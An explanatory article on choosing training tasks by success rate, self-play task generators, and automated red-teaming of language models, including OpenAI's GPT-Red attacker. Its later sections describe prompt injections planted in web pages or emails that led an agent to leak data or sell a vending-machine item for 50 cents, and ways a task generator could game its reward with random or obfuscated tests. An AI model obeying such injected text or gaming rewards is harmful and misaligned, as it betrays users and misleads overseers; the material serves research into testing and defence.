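| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trainer can estimate learnability just by running the learner, without a second agent or knowing which tasks are solvable. Rutherford and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in two simple settings, always choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Their own explanation covers only improvement on the chosen task, not whether the skill will help with other tasks.

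### Testing on the worst few percent

By 2024 researchers had proposed several training methods that they said sought out levels with high regret. A level is one layout of a maze or room. The methods estimated regret partly from the agent's predictions of its reward. Rutherford and colleagues checked two common estimates on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved.

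One estimate did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. As a result, the existing methods trained the robot mostly on levels it could already solve. Its average success rate on the levels they chose was between 84% and 97%. The average learnability of those levels was 0.01 or 0.02, about the same as for randomly generated levels.

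Every 50 training updates, the researchers' own method runs the robot on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), and trains it on those. The chosen levels had an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, and the robot solved them 59% of the time. Because the extra runs take time, the researchers gave their method fewer training updates so that its total computing time matched a rival method's.

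To compare the trained agents, the researchers generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, such as the bottom 1%, and counted only the new runs. The rerun matters because some levels look hard by chance. If an agent had a 90% chance of solving each level, it would still solve the unluckiest 1% only about six times in the first ten runs.

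The methods had similar average success rates over all 10,000 levels, but on the worst few percent, agents trained on learnable levels did clearly better than those trained with the existing methods. The same happened on a standard set of grid mazes, although the methods had performed similarly on test mazes designed by people. On grid mazes with half as many walls, however, all the methods performed about equally, and some of the existing methods were slightly ahead on the worst levels.

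#### What happens when every level is solvable

Rutherford and colleagues also trained the robot with an ideal version of regret. This version chose the levels the robot failed most often, but only from levels the researchers knew to be solvable. It did as well as learnability on both the worst levels and levels that people had designed. Without this restriction, the same score performed poorly because it favoured impossible levels.

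Worst-case task selection appears to have failed mainly because the tasks were invalid. Selecting levels by learnability automatically excludes impossible ones, which is a big advantage when nobody can check whether a level is solvable. But the half-solved levels were no better for training than the hardest solvable ones.

That result may depend on how the robot earned rewards. It received a small reward for each step towards the goal and a penalty for hitting a wall, so it could learn something even from a level it never finished. A language model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can't learn this way from a task it never solves.

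Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks without random outcomes, because learnability, like uncertainty sampling, would favour a coin toss.

### Why unanimous results teach nothing

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

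If all eight answers are correct, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is again 0. The model learns nothing from its answers in either case, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning have the same difficulty when none of their attacks work. The chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The size of the expected update depends on p as well. Let g₊ be the average direction in which training on a correct answer moves the model's parameters, and g₋ the same for a wrong answer. In a large group, a share p of the answers is correct, each with an advantage of 1 − p, and a share 1 − p is wrong, each with an advantage of −p. Adding these up gives

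expected update = p(1 − p)g₊ − (1 − p)p g₋ = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

So learnability appears again, this time as a multiplier on the update.

| Success probability | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Learnability, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The multiplier is then √(p(1 − p)), which falls more slowly as p moves away from 0.5, so a problem with p = 0.1 gets 60% of the peak multiplier instead of 36%. In every version, g₊ − g₋ varies between problems, so problems with the same p can change the model by different amounts and in different directions.

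### Models that write their own problems

A developer who runs out of suitable problems can have a language model write more. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. This is a form of self-play, in which a system learns from competing or working with itself. R-Zero (2025) uses one model to write questions and another to answer them.

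In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model reads an outside document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The same model then tries to answer the question without seeing the document.

The methods reward the question writer differently. *Absolute Zero* gives a reward of 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, provided some succeed and some fail. This is close to worst-case search with impossible tasks removed. SPICE's reward peaks when half the attempts succeed. Liu and colleagues also tried a threshold rule that gives 1 for any task with mixed results. With eight attempts, the rewards are as follows.

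| Correct attempts out of eight | *Absolute Zero* | Threshold | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 8 | None | 0 | 0.04 |

R-Zero's reward doesn't fit in this table because it depends on how often the model's attempts agree, not on whether they are correct. It peaks when half of the attempts give the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. If four of eight attempts give 12 and the other four each give a different wrong answer, the question gets the full reward even though the model never answers it correctly. If all eight attempts give 12, R-Zero treats the question as too easy.

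Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model using each reward and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks. Before training, the model's overall score was 35.8%.

| Reward for the question writer | General reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Overall, as published (%) | Overall, all 11 benchmarks counted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 35.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
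| R-Zero | 33.9 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Threshold | 31.6 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 30.8 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 41.9 |

The two rewards that peak for tasks solved about half the time did best, but the published overall scores seem too low for every reward except SPICE's. Weighting all 11 benchmarks equally leaves SPICE's score unchanged and raises the other three, which reduces SPICE's lead over R-Zero's reward from 1.3 points to 0.8. The published table gives no margins of error.

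This comparison also hides the main weakness of measuring agreement, because it tested R-Zero's reward within SPICE, where the documents supplied the correct answers. The full R-Zero method has no answer key and treats the most common answer as correct. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63% during training, so the model was increasingly learning from its own mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding disagreement among several solvers instead, similar to the committees used in active learning. This method would also miss a mistake that every solver makes.

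Any reward that targets a success rate of exactly 50% is sensitive to noise. In eight attempts, a task with a true success rate of 50% has a 29% chance of being solved either at most twice or at least six times. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian et al., 2026) trains models to use software tools and gives the full difficulty reward across a range of success rates around 50%, so that the task writer doesn't lose reward because of an unlucky sample. The difficulty reward is zero if no attempt succeeds, since such tasks are often ambiguous or impossible.

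### How a generator can game the target

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies what such rewards encourage. In the paper, a model puts bugs into real software and then tries to fix them. A bug is valid only if it passes a series of checks, for example that some tests pass before the bug is added and fail afterwards. The reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, but if every attempt fails, the reward is −0.8.

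The reward rises as bugs get harder, then drops suddenly when no attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the average reward for a bug with success probability p works out as

1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)^8)

The term (1 − p)^8 is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The average reward is 0.09 at p = 0.5 and −0.68 at p = 0.01. It is highest, at 0.37, when p is about 0.26, although Wei and colleagues describe the best target as around 0.2. More attempts would lower the target, to about 0.06 with 64 attempts, because they make it easier to tell a very hard bug from an impossible one.

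Wei and colleagues then describe ways the bug writer could hit the target without teaching the solver anything. It could add a test that passes at random 20% of the time. If the developers banned random tests, it could write a test that calculates a number from the text of the solver's code and passes for one in five of the possible results. If they protected the tests, it could hide a random fault in the program and scramble the code so that nobody could find the fault.

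A generator could also stick to one narrow skill. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the generator can add digits until the success rate is right, then add more whenever the solver improves. Or it can combine several moderately difficult tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver completes each of three independent tasks 63% of the time, it will complete all three about 25% of the time. The tasks would always appear to be at the right difficulty, but the solver would never practice most of the skills it needs.

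These strategies are theoretical, and the actual system did improve. After training, it solved 10.4 percentage points more tasks on one benchmark of real software problems and 7.8 points more on another. But the difficulty target contributed very little, since the results were nearly as good when the researchers rewarded the bug writer only for producing valid bugs. The researchers suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the bug writer little information about how to make a better bug.

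The instructions for creating bugs made a clearer difference. A plain request for a bug tended to produce trivial one-line changes and the weakest training. Asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and asking it to add bugs based on the software's history worked best. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on varied, real material and keeping the generator close to its instructions.

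In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write and solve planning problems, such as how to divide a limited budget. Rewarding the writer for problems with a rich structure, in which many constraints share variables, produced a better solver than rewarding it for the solve rate. Difficulty still affected the reward indirectly, because the researchers used problems of medium difficulty to set the target for structure.

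### Equal success rates, unequal value

*CompassPlay* (2026) bases its self-play method on the objection that tasks with the same success rate can teach different things. A chess player might solve half of the endgame puzzles and half of the crosswords they try, but only the endgame puzzles would help much in a tournament.

To estimate how useful a task is, the method compares two gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error on a task would change with each of its parameters. One gradient comes from the proposed task with a correct solution, and the other from a set of reference problems that represent the skill the developers want. For a small training step,

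fall in reference error ≈ step size × (task gradient · reference gradient)

The dot is the inner product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. A task could therefore score well just by having a large gradient, so the reward uses only the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Only tasks that the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others can receive this reward.

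The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on coding tasks it had written itself, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference. They compared the new reward with the one from *Absolute Zero*, running each three times. The new reward led to higher average accuracy on both coding benchmarks (58.4% against 56.9%) and mathematics (50.4% against 47.7%). The gain in mathematics is less certain because those scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the new reward. Mathematics was also not wholly new to the training, since the reference problems had guided the choice of tasks.

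In a single run without any reward for the task writer, the model scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics. So the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero* seems to have helped with coding, the subject of the tasks, but not with mathematics.

In a second experiment, one model wrote theorems for another to prove. The writer started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof also served as the reference. Under the new reward, the writer could score highly by repeating the original theorem. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40. The researchers then suppressed the copying by multiplying the new reward by a measure of how much each theorem differed from the original.

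### Are harder tasks better?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argue in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that developers with a limited budget should train on the hardest problems. They had models attempt each problem in a pool five or ten times, then trained the models with GRPO on one tenth of the pool. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

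| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best every time, but this doesn't directly compare them with half-solved problems, because "middle" means close to the pool's median difficulty, whatever the success rate there. Five attempts also give only a crude measure of difficulty, since a model with a 0.2 chance of solving a problem would fail all five about a third of the time.

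The more important difference is that Pikus and colleagues chose the problems once, before training. As a model improves, it soon masters problems it used to solve half the time, and they stop providing a signal. The researchers measured the share of training steps that had a mixture of right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 34% with the hardest problems, 25% with the middle ones and 4% with the easiest. Across all their runs, models with more mixed steps tended to improve more. So a fixed set of problems should start out harder than the halfway point, while a method that keeps choosing new problems can stay closer to it.

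The advantage of hard problems also varied. For Phi-4, choosing hard problems was only about one point better than choosing at random. For a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gains ranged from 36.5 points with the easiest problems to 40.3 with the hardest. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, only when it was trained on the hardest problems. But the test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40% was one more correct answer.

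#### The edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) define useful difficulty differently. They recommend training on problems at the model's "edge of competence", meaning those it fails on a single try but solves at least once in many.

Researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 tries. On problems of the original lengths, reinforcement learning made the first try more reliable but didn't raise the 128-try score. Training on problems at the edge of the model's ability, with 11 to 14 operations, consistently raised the 128-try score on longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points.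 Training only on problems that were already familiar or far too hard didn't reliably extend what the model could solve.

The success probability at the edge in this sense can be far below one half. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in 128 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^128. This reaches 50% when p is 0.0054, or about one success in 185 tries. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, but 92% of groups of eight answers would be all wrong and provide no signal. A model learns slowly from such problems, though they can teach it to solve problems it almost never could before.

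### Good for training, poor for testing

A task can be a useful test, because the result reveals something about the system, even if training on it wouldn't make the learner better. For example, a robot in a sealed room can't reach its goal, so the room has no learnability, but an engineer would still want to know whether the robot stops safely or keeps driving into the wall.

A task that a learner has practised may be a poor test, because success could reflect memory of that task. Success rates on self-generated tasks are also hard to interpret, because the tasks change along with the solver. To measure progress, Liu and colleagues had to hold either the question writer or the solver fixed. With the question writer fixed, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85% during training; with the solver fixed, its success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the questions got harder. If both had improved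 equally, the rate might have stayed at 55% despite the progress.

Training can also tolerate more bad tasks than testing. Wei and colleagues note that problems that are too easy or too hard make training less efficient but do not harm it. But in a test, impossible items inflate the failure rate, as the unanswerable questions did in the earlier pool of 10,000.

The two aims differ most on rare failures. A task generator that aims for tasks solved half the time will avoid a prompt that leads to a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the prompt appears in training, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will contain only safe answers, and the model will learn nothing about the danger from them. A model can therefore become much more capable by training on tasks it solves about half the time and still keep its rare failures.

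Rutherford and colleagues chose training levels by learnability, but evaluated performance on the levels where the agents did worst, out of a large random sample.

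## Searching for the inputs that fail most

A tester can find the mazes a robot handles worst by running it on 10,000 random mazes and studying the 1% where it performs worst. This won't work for a chatbot if only one request in ten million makes it do something dangerous. Criminals also won't choose their requests at random, so testers search for dangerous inputs on purpose, and some now train an AI model to do the searching.

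### How OpenAI trained an attacker

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It mainly attempts prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time.

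Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training software gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and one place to insert text, for example a search result. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it. When the attacker submits a final version, the software restarts the defender with that text in place.

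The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it both resists the attack and finishes its original task. Without the second condition, the defender could earn its reward by doing nothing.

GPT-Red's reward for a prompt injection depends only on whether the attack works. GPT-Red was also trained to get models to answer harmful requests, and for those a grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. This scoring pushes GPT-Red towards severe failures rather than the easiest ones to cause.

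OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of one of the company's recent commercial models.

#### Keeping the attacks valid

An attacker can cheat, much like the maze generator that walled off the goal. For example, it might rewrite a part of the defender's tools that no real attacker could reach. OpenAI's software therefore checks each final attack with both ordinary code and language models, and gives no reward for invalid ones. For harmful requests, it also rejects any attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

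Attackers can also exploit mistakes in the grading. In one training exercise, the defender had instructions never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. A person reading the results would probably not call the Chinese reply a safety failure, but it counts as much as a real one in the attack success rate.

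#### Training against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that never changed got better at beating it but did worse against others.

OpenAI's solution was to train GPT-Red against many defenders, including ones that resist different kinds of attack, so that no single trick works on all of them. Wallace and colleagues checked this with an early version that had trained against nine fixed defenders. They replayed the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Some no longer worked, so the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of particular models.

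When the defenders are learning too, the attacker's success rate drops whenever a defender learns to block one strategy and recovers when the attacker finds another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later.

### GPT-Red compared with people

In late 2025, people competed publicly to attack AI agents with prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from that competition and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that AI models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first. It did better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red, which could also practise, found working attacks in the most scenarios. So part of GPT-Red's advantage over people came from practising on the defender and part from its training.

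The comparison measured how well GPT-Red and people could reach a goal that somebody else had set, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red is better at red-teaming in general. A red-teamer looking for unforeseen problems also has to think of the goal, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in its office that an AI agent runs as a small business. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

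### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, and then tested the result in several ways.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios like those of the 2025 challenge | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 challenge | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks, and types of task, that OpenAI had kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best one |

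The figure for new attacks is low partly because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The human attacks were old and couldn't be adapted to a new target. The attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training better indicate how GPT-5.6 would handle something unfamiliar, and many of those attacks still worked. But they aren't typical, because OpenAI deliberately kept the strongest attacks for testing.

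A 4% success rate per attempt also doesn't determine how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. With 25 attempts per scenario, the attacker would succeed at least once in only 4% of scenarios if attacks always worked in those scenarios and never in the rest, but in 64% if every attempt had an independent 4% chance.

### Attackers need partial success too

An attacker trained by comparing a group of its own attempts learns nothing from a goal it always or never reaches, just like a model learning mathematics. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded how often this happened. A 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, a smaller model answered them, and a judge scored each attack 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker then trained on the results with GRPO and repeated the process 24 times.

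At the start, about 4% of the attacks succeeded, and 39% of the goals had both successes and failures to learn from. By the end, 40% of the attacks succeeded and 89% of the goals had mixed results. If every goal had been equally hard at the start, a 4% success rate would have produced mixed results for about half of them. The actual figure of 39% suggests that the early successes were concentrated on the easier goals.

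An attacker that learns from its successes would learn little from a very safe defender. It will improve mainly on goals it can already reach sometimes, even if the most dangerous failure involves a goal it has never reached. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, but this requires that the attacker sometimes succeeds.

GPT-Red's training offers several kinds of partial success. Some of its defenders are older models that are easier to beat. The reward for harmful answers is graded, so a partly harmful answer earns some credit. When GPT-Red practises on a defender, it often sees how probable the defender's words were, which can show that a failed attack came close to working.

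Practice helps because each attempt can build on the last. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared a series of attempts, each informed by the earlier ones, with the same number of independent attempts. The attacker reached more of the goals with the series, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

In one exercise, GPT-Red had to discover a four-digit PIN, and it learned to split the remaining possibilities into groups with each query. Fourteen yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to get either answer, would be enough to cover all 10,000 PINs. The doctor looking for the boundary between benign and malignant tumours does the same kind of search. GPT-Red's goal is to find a failure, but the quickest way to reach it is still to ask questions whose answers are uncertain.

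### Finding the same failure over and over

Successful attackers tend to become repetitive. Tava measured this by having the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 goals that it hadn't trained on. Software turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between attacks for the same goal. Tava's score, called attack diversity retention, is that distance divided by its value before training. A score of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training, and 0.5 means they are half as far apart.

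In three training runs, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt at each goal rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Over the same period, diversity retention fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Some of that fall came from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length gave scores of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

#### Does a changing defender help?

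A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It compared an attacker whose defender also kept learning with one whose defender stayed frozen. In a third version, both learned, but the attacker did so at half the usual rate. The table shows diversity retention and the share of all attacks that succeeded against the original, untrained defender.

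| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Attacks that succeeded, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half of its variety, while the one facing a learning defender had lost only about a tenth. By iteration 24 the two attackers had almost equal variety, so the learning defender had delayed the loss but not prevented it.

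The delay may be shorter than it appears from these figures. Tava ran each version only once, and the first two columns already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before the learning defender had changed. The three runs in the earlier study, which also used a learning defender, scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. The frozen defender's 0.496 is still lower than any of these, but 0.891 looks unusually high.

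#### A reward for success alone

Tava considered six possible causes and concluded that the most likely one is the reward, which is given only for success. Successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole at each of the 72 updates in the earlier runs. A new attack was also 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the previous attack it most resembled had succeeded rather than failed, whether or not the defender was learning. Training on success therefore favours attacks that are already similar to one another.

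The effect can be strong even when the most common attack is only slightly better than the others. Late in the run with a learning defender, about 85% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, averaging 60.5% overall. GRPO compares each attack with the average for its group, so if every goal followed this pattern, attacks with the common opening would be 1.5 points above average and the others 8.5 points below. Training would then make the others rarer, even though they still worked about half the time.

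Tava didn't test a different reward, so the evidence that its reward caused the narrowing is indirect. A bias in the judge toward a certain style of attack could also have caused it.

A tester who collects 1,000 successful attacks may therefore have found the same weakness 1,000 times. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) add that a search which only maximises attack success may produce prompts that real users would be unlikely to write. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks remain varied, but they base this on reading the attacks and don't report a measurement like Tava's, so it is hard to tell how much variety GPT-Red lost in training.

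### The gap between attacker and target

Attack success also depends on how capable the attacker is compared with its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairs of language models. They removed the attackers' safety training so they wouldn't refuse to take part, then gave each one 50 harmful goals from HarmBench and up to 25 attempts at each. They defined the attack success rate as the share of goals the attacker reached at least once.

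As a measure of general capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. If the attacker answers a share A of the questions correctly and the target a share T, the capability gap is

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

They then fitted an S-shaped curve for each target, where S is the attack success rate:

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k × gap + c)))

The slope k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and c sets how easy the target is to attack when the two models are equally capable. If k is 1 and c is 0, an attacker that scores 50% on the exam will reach half of its goals against a target that also scores 50%, but only 20% against a target that scores 80%.

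This has the same form as the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the attacker as the test-taker and the target as the item. Success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. When the capability gap (attacker minus target) was below −3.5, attackers never achieved more than 20% of their goals. An attacker that scores 10% and a target that scores 79% have a gap of about −3.5.

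General capability doesn't fully explain how often attacks succeed. Three early Llama models were much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the overall trend. Attackers also needed a bigger capability advantage to succeed as often against the Llama 3 family as against other models. The researchers attribute this to stronger safety training. Training can also strengthen the attacker. GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5, the model it started from, when both could practise on the defender.

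#### Choosing an attacker

A low attack success rate can mean that the target is safe or that the attacker is weak. If a company tests each new model with the same attacker, the rate should fall as the models become more capable, even if their safety training stays the same. But the new models might be just as vulnerable to an attacker that has improved along with them.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective for this reason. They represent a person as an attacker that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and extend the curve to more capable targets. But no people took part in the experiments, and an exam score may be a poor measure of how well someone can manipulate a chatbot. There is some evidence of this in their own results, where an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social science than to those in science and mathematics. People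 can also use AI models to help them attack.

The curve also suggests that the best attacker for comparing two targets is one that succeeds about half the time. If one target is slightly more vulnerable than another, with a c that is 0.5 higher, an attacker that reaches 50% of its goals against the safer target will reach 62% against the other, a difference of six goals out of 50. An attacker that reaches 2% against the safer target will reach 3.3% against the other, which is less than one extra goal. An attacker that nearly always succeeds will also show little difference between the targets. A tester looking for the worst failure, however, needs the strongest attacker available.

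The halfway point also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts were independent, a 50% chance of success within 25 attempts would mean only a 2.7% chance on each.

### Why found failures look worse than they are

An input may fail once by chance. If a tester reruns only the inputs that failed, some will pass even though the system has not changed.

The earlier pool of 10,000 inputs shows how large this effect can be. Running every input once produces about 759 failures, and the failure rate among those inputs is 100% because the tester chose them for failing. On a second run, the 499 unanswerable questions and the severe input fail again, but only about 125 of the 250 borderline inputs do, and the nine routine ones almost certainly pass, so the failure rate drops to 82%. If the tester had removed the unanswerable questions beforehand, it would drop to 48%.

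In general, write f for an input's true chance of failing. The input gets onto the list with probability f and fails again with probability f, so among the listed inputs

expected failure rate on a second run = average of f² / average of f

Both averages are over the whole pool. If every input has the same f, say 10%, the second run has a failure rate of 10%, because the inputs the search found had failed the first time only by chance. If every f is either 0 or 1, the second run repeats the first exactly. Most real systems are somewhere between these two cases.

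Picking the best of many attacks exaggerates success in the same way. Suppose an attacker writes 100 attacks that each have a 10% chance of working, and tries each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one of them succeeds four or more times, which would make it look at least four times as good as it is.

This can make useless retraining look successful. A developer who collects 260 failures, retrains the model and sees only 126 of them fail again may conclude that retraining fixed half of the problems. In the pool without unanswerable questions, the developer should expect the same numbers without retraining. To measure the effect of retraining, the developer has to rerun the old model on the same inputs and compare its new results with the retrained model's.

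Fresh runs can still miss rare failures. A dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in another 1,000. Fresh runs also don't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the grading code in OpenAI's exercise always counts Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, rerunning the attack will repeat the false result, so someone has to read the answer to catch the error.

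### A benchmark made from easy mistakes

Worst-case search can also work without an attacker, by collecting ordinary questions that AI models have got wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used mistakes that people had shared on social media to identify 23 basic skills. They wrote new questions for each skill and tried each question four times on each of five models. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be simple to explain and easy for people to answer, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd.

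The filter sets a low bar, since a question needs only one wrong answer in 20 to pass. If each of the five models had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still have an 18% chance of passing, and at 95% it would have a 64% chance. Some questions are therefore probably in the benchmark because of one unlucky answer. The filter also selects questions that are generally harder than everyday ones, so the error rate on them likely overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

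#### One try or every try

The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four close variants of one task. The researchers ran 18 models on all the questions. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of them correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

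If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few families. On average, the top five models each make mistakes in about 14% of the families. If 3% of their answers are wrong overall, they get roughly a fifth of the answers in those families wrong.

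The five models could answer the questions in those families. All five scored 100% when only one of four tries had to be correct. The weakest of the 18 models did almost as well on that lenient score, but some of them scored up to 80 percentage points lower on the strict one.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so a question with images produced, on average, at least 1.9 times as many errors as a text-only question. More reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

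#### Why an adaptive test would skip these questions

An adaptive test would rarely give a leading model a question about how many mugs have no steam, because the answer would provide too little information about the model's ability. A question with a 97% chance of success and a discrimination of 1 provides 0.029 units of Fisher information, less than an eighth of the 0.25 units from a question with a 50% chance of success and the same discrimination. If slips on easy questions have little to do with general ability, the fitted discrimination will be lower. At a discrimination of 0.5, the question with a 97% chance of success provides 0.007 units.

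The test could also mispredict how the model does on the questions it skipped, since these slips resemble the lapses that trials near the 50% point don't reveal. If a model's ability is five units above the mug question's difficulty and the discrimination is 1, the fitted curve predicts an error rate of 0.7%, even if the true rate is 3%.

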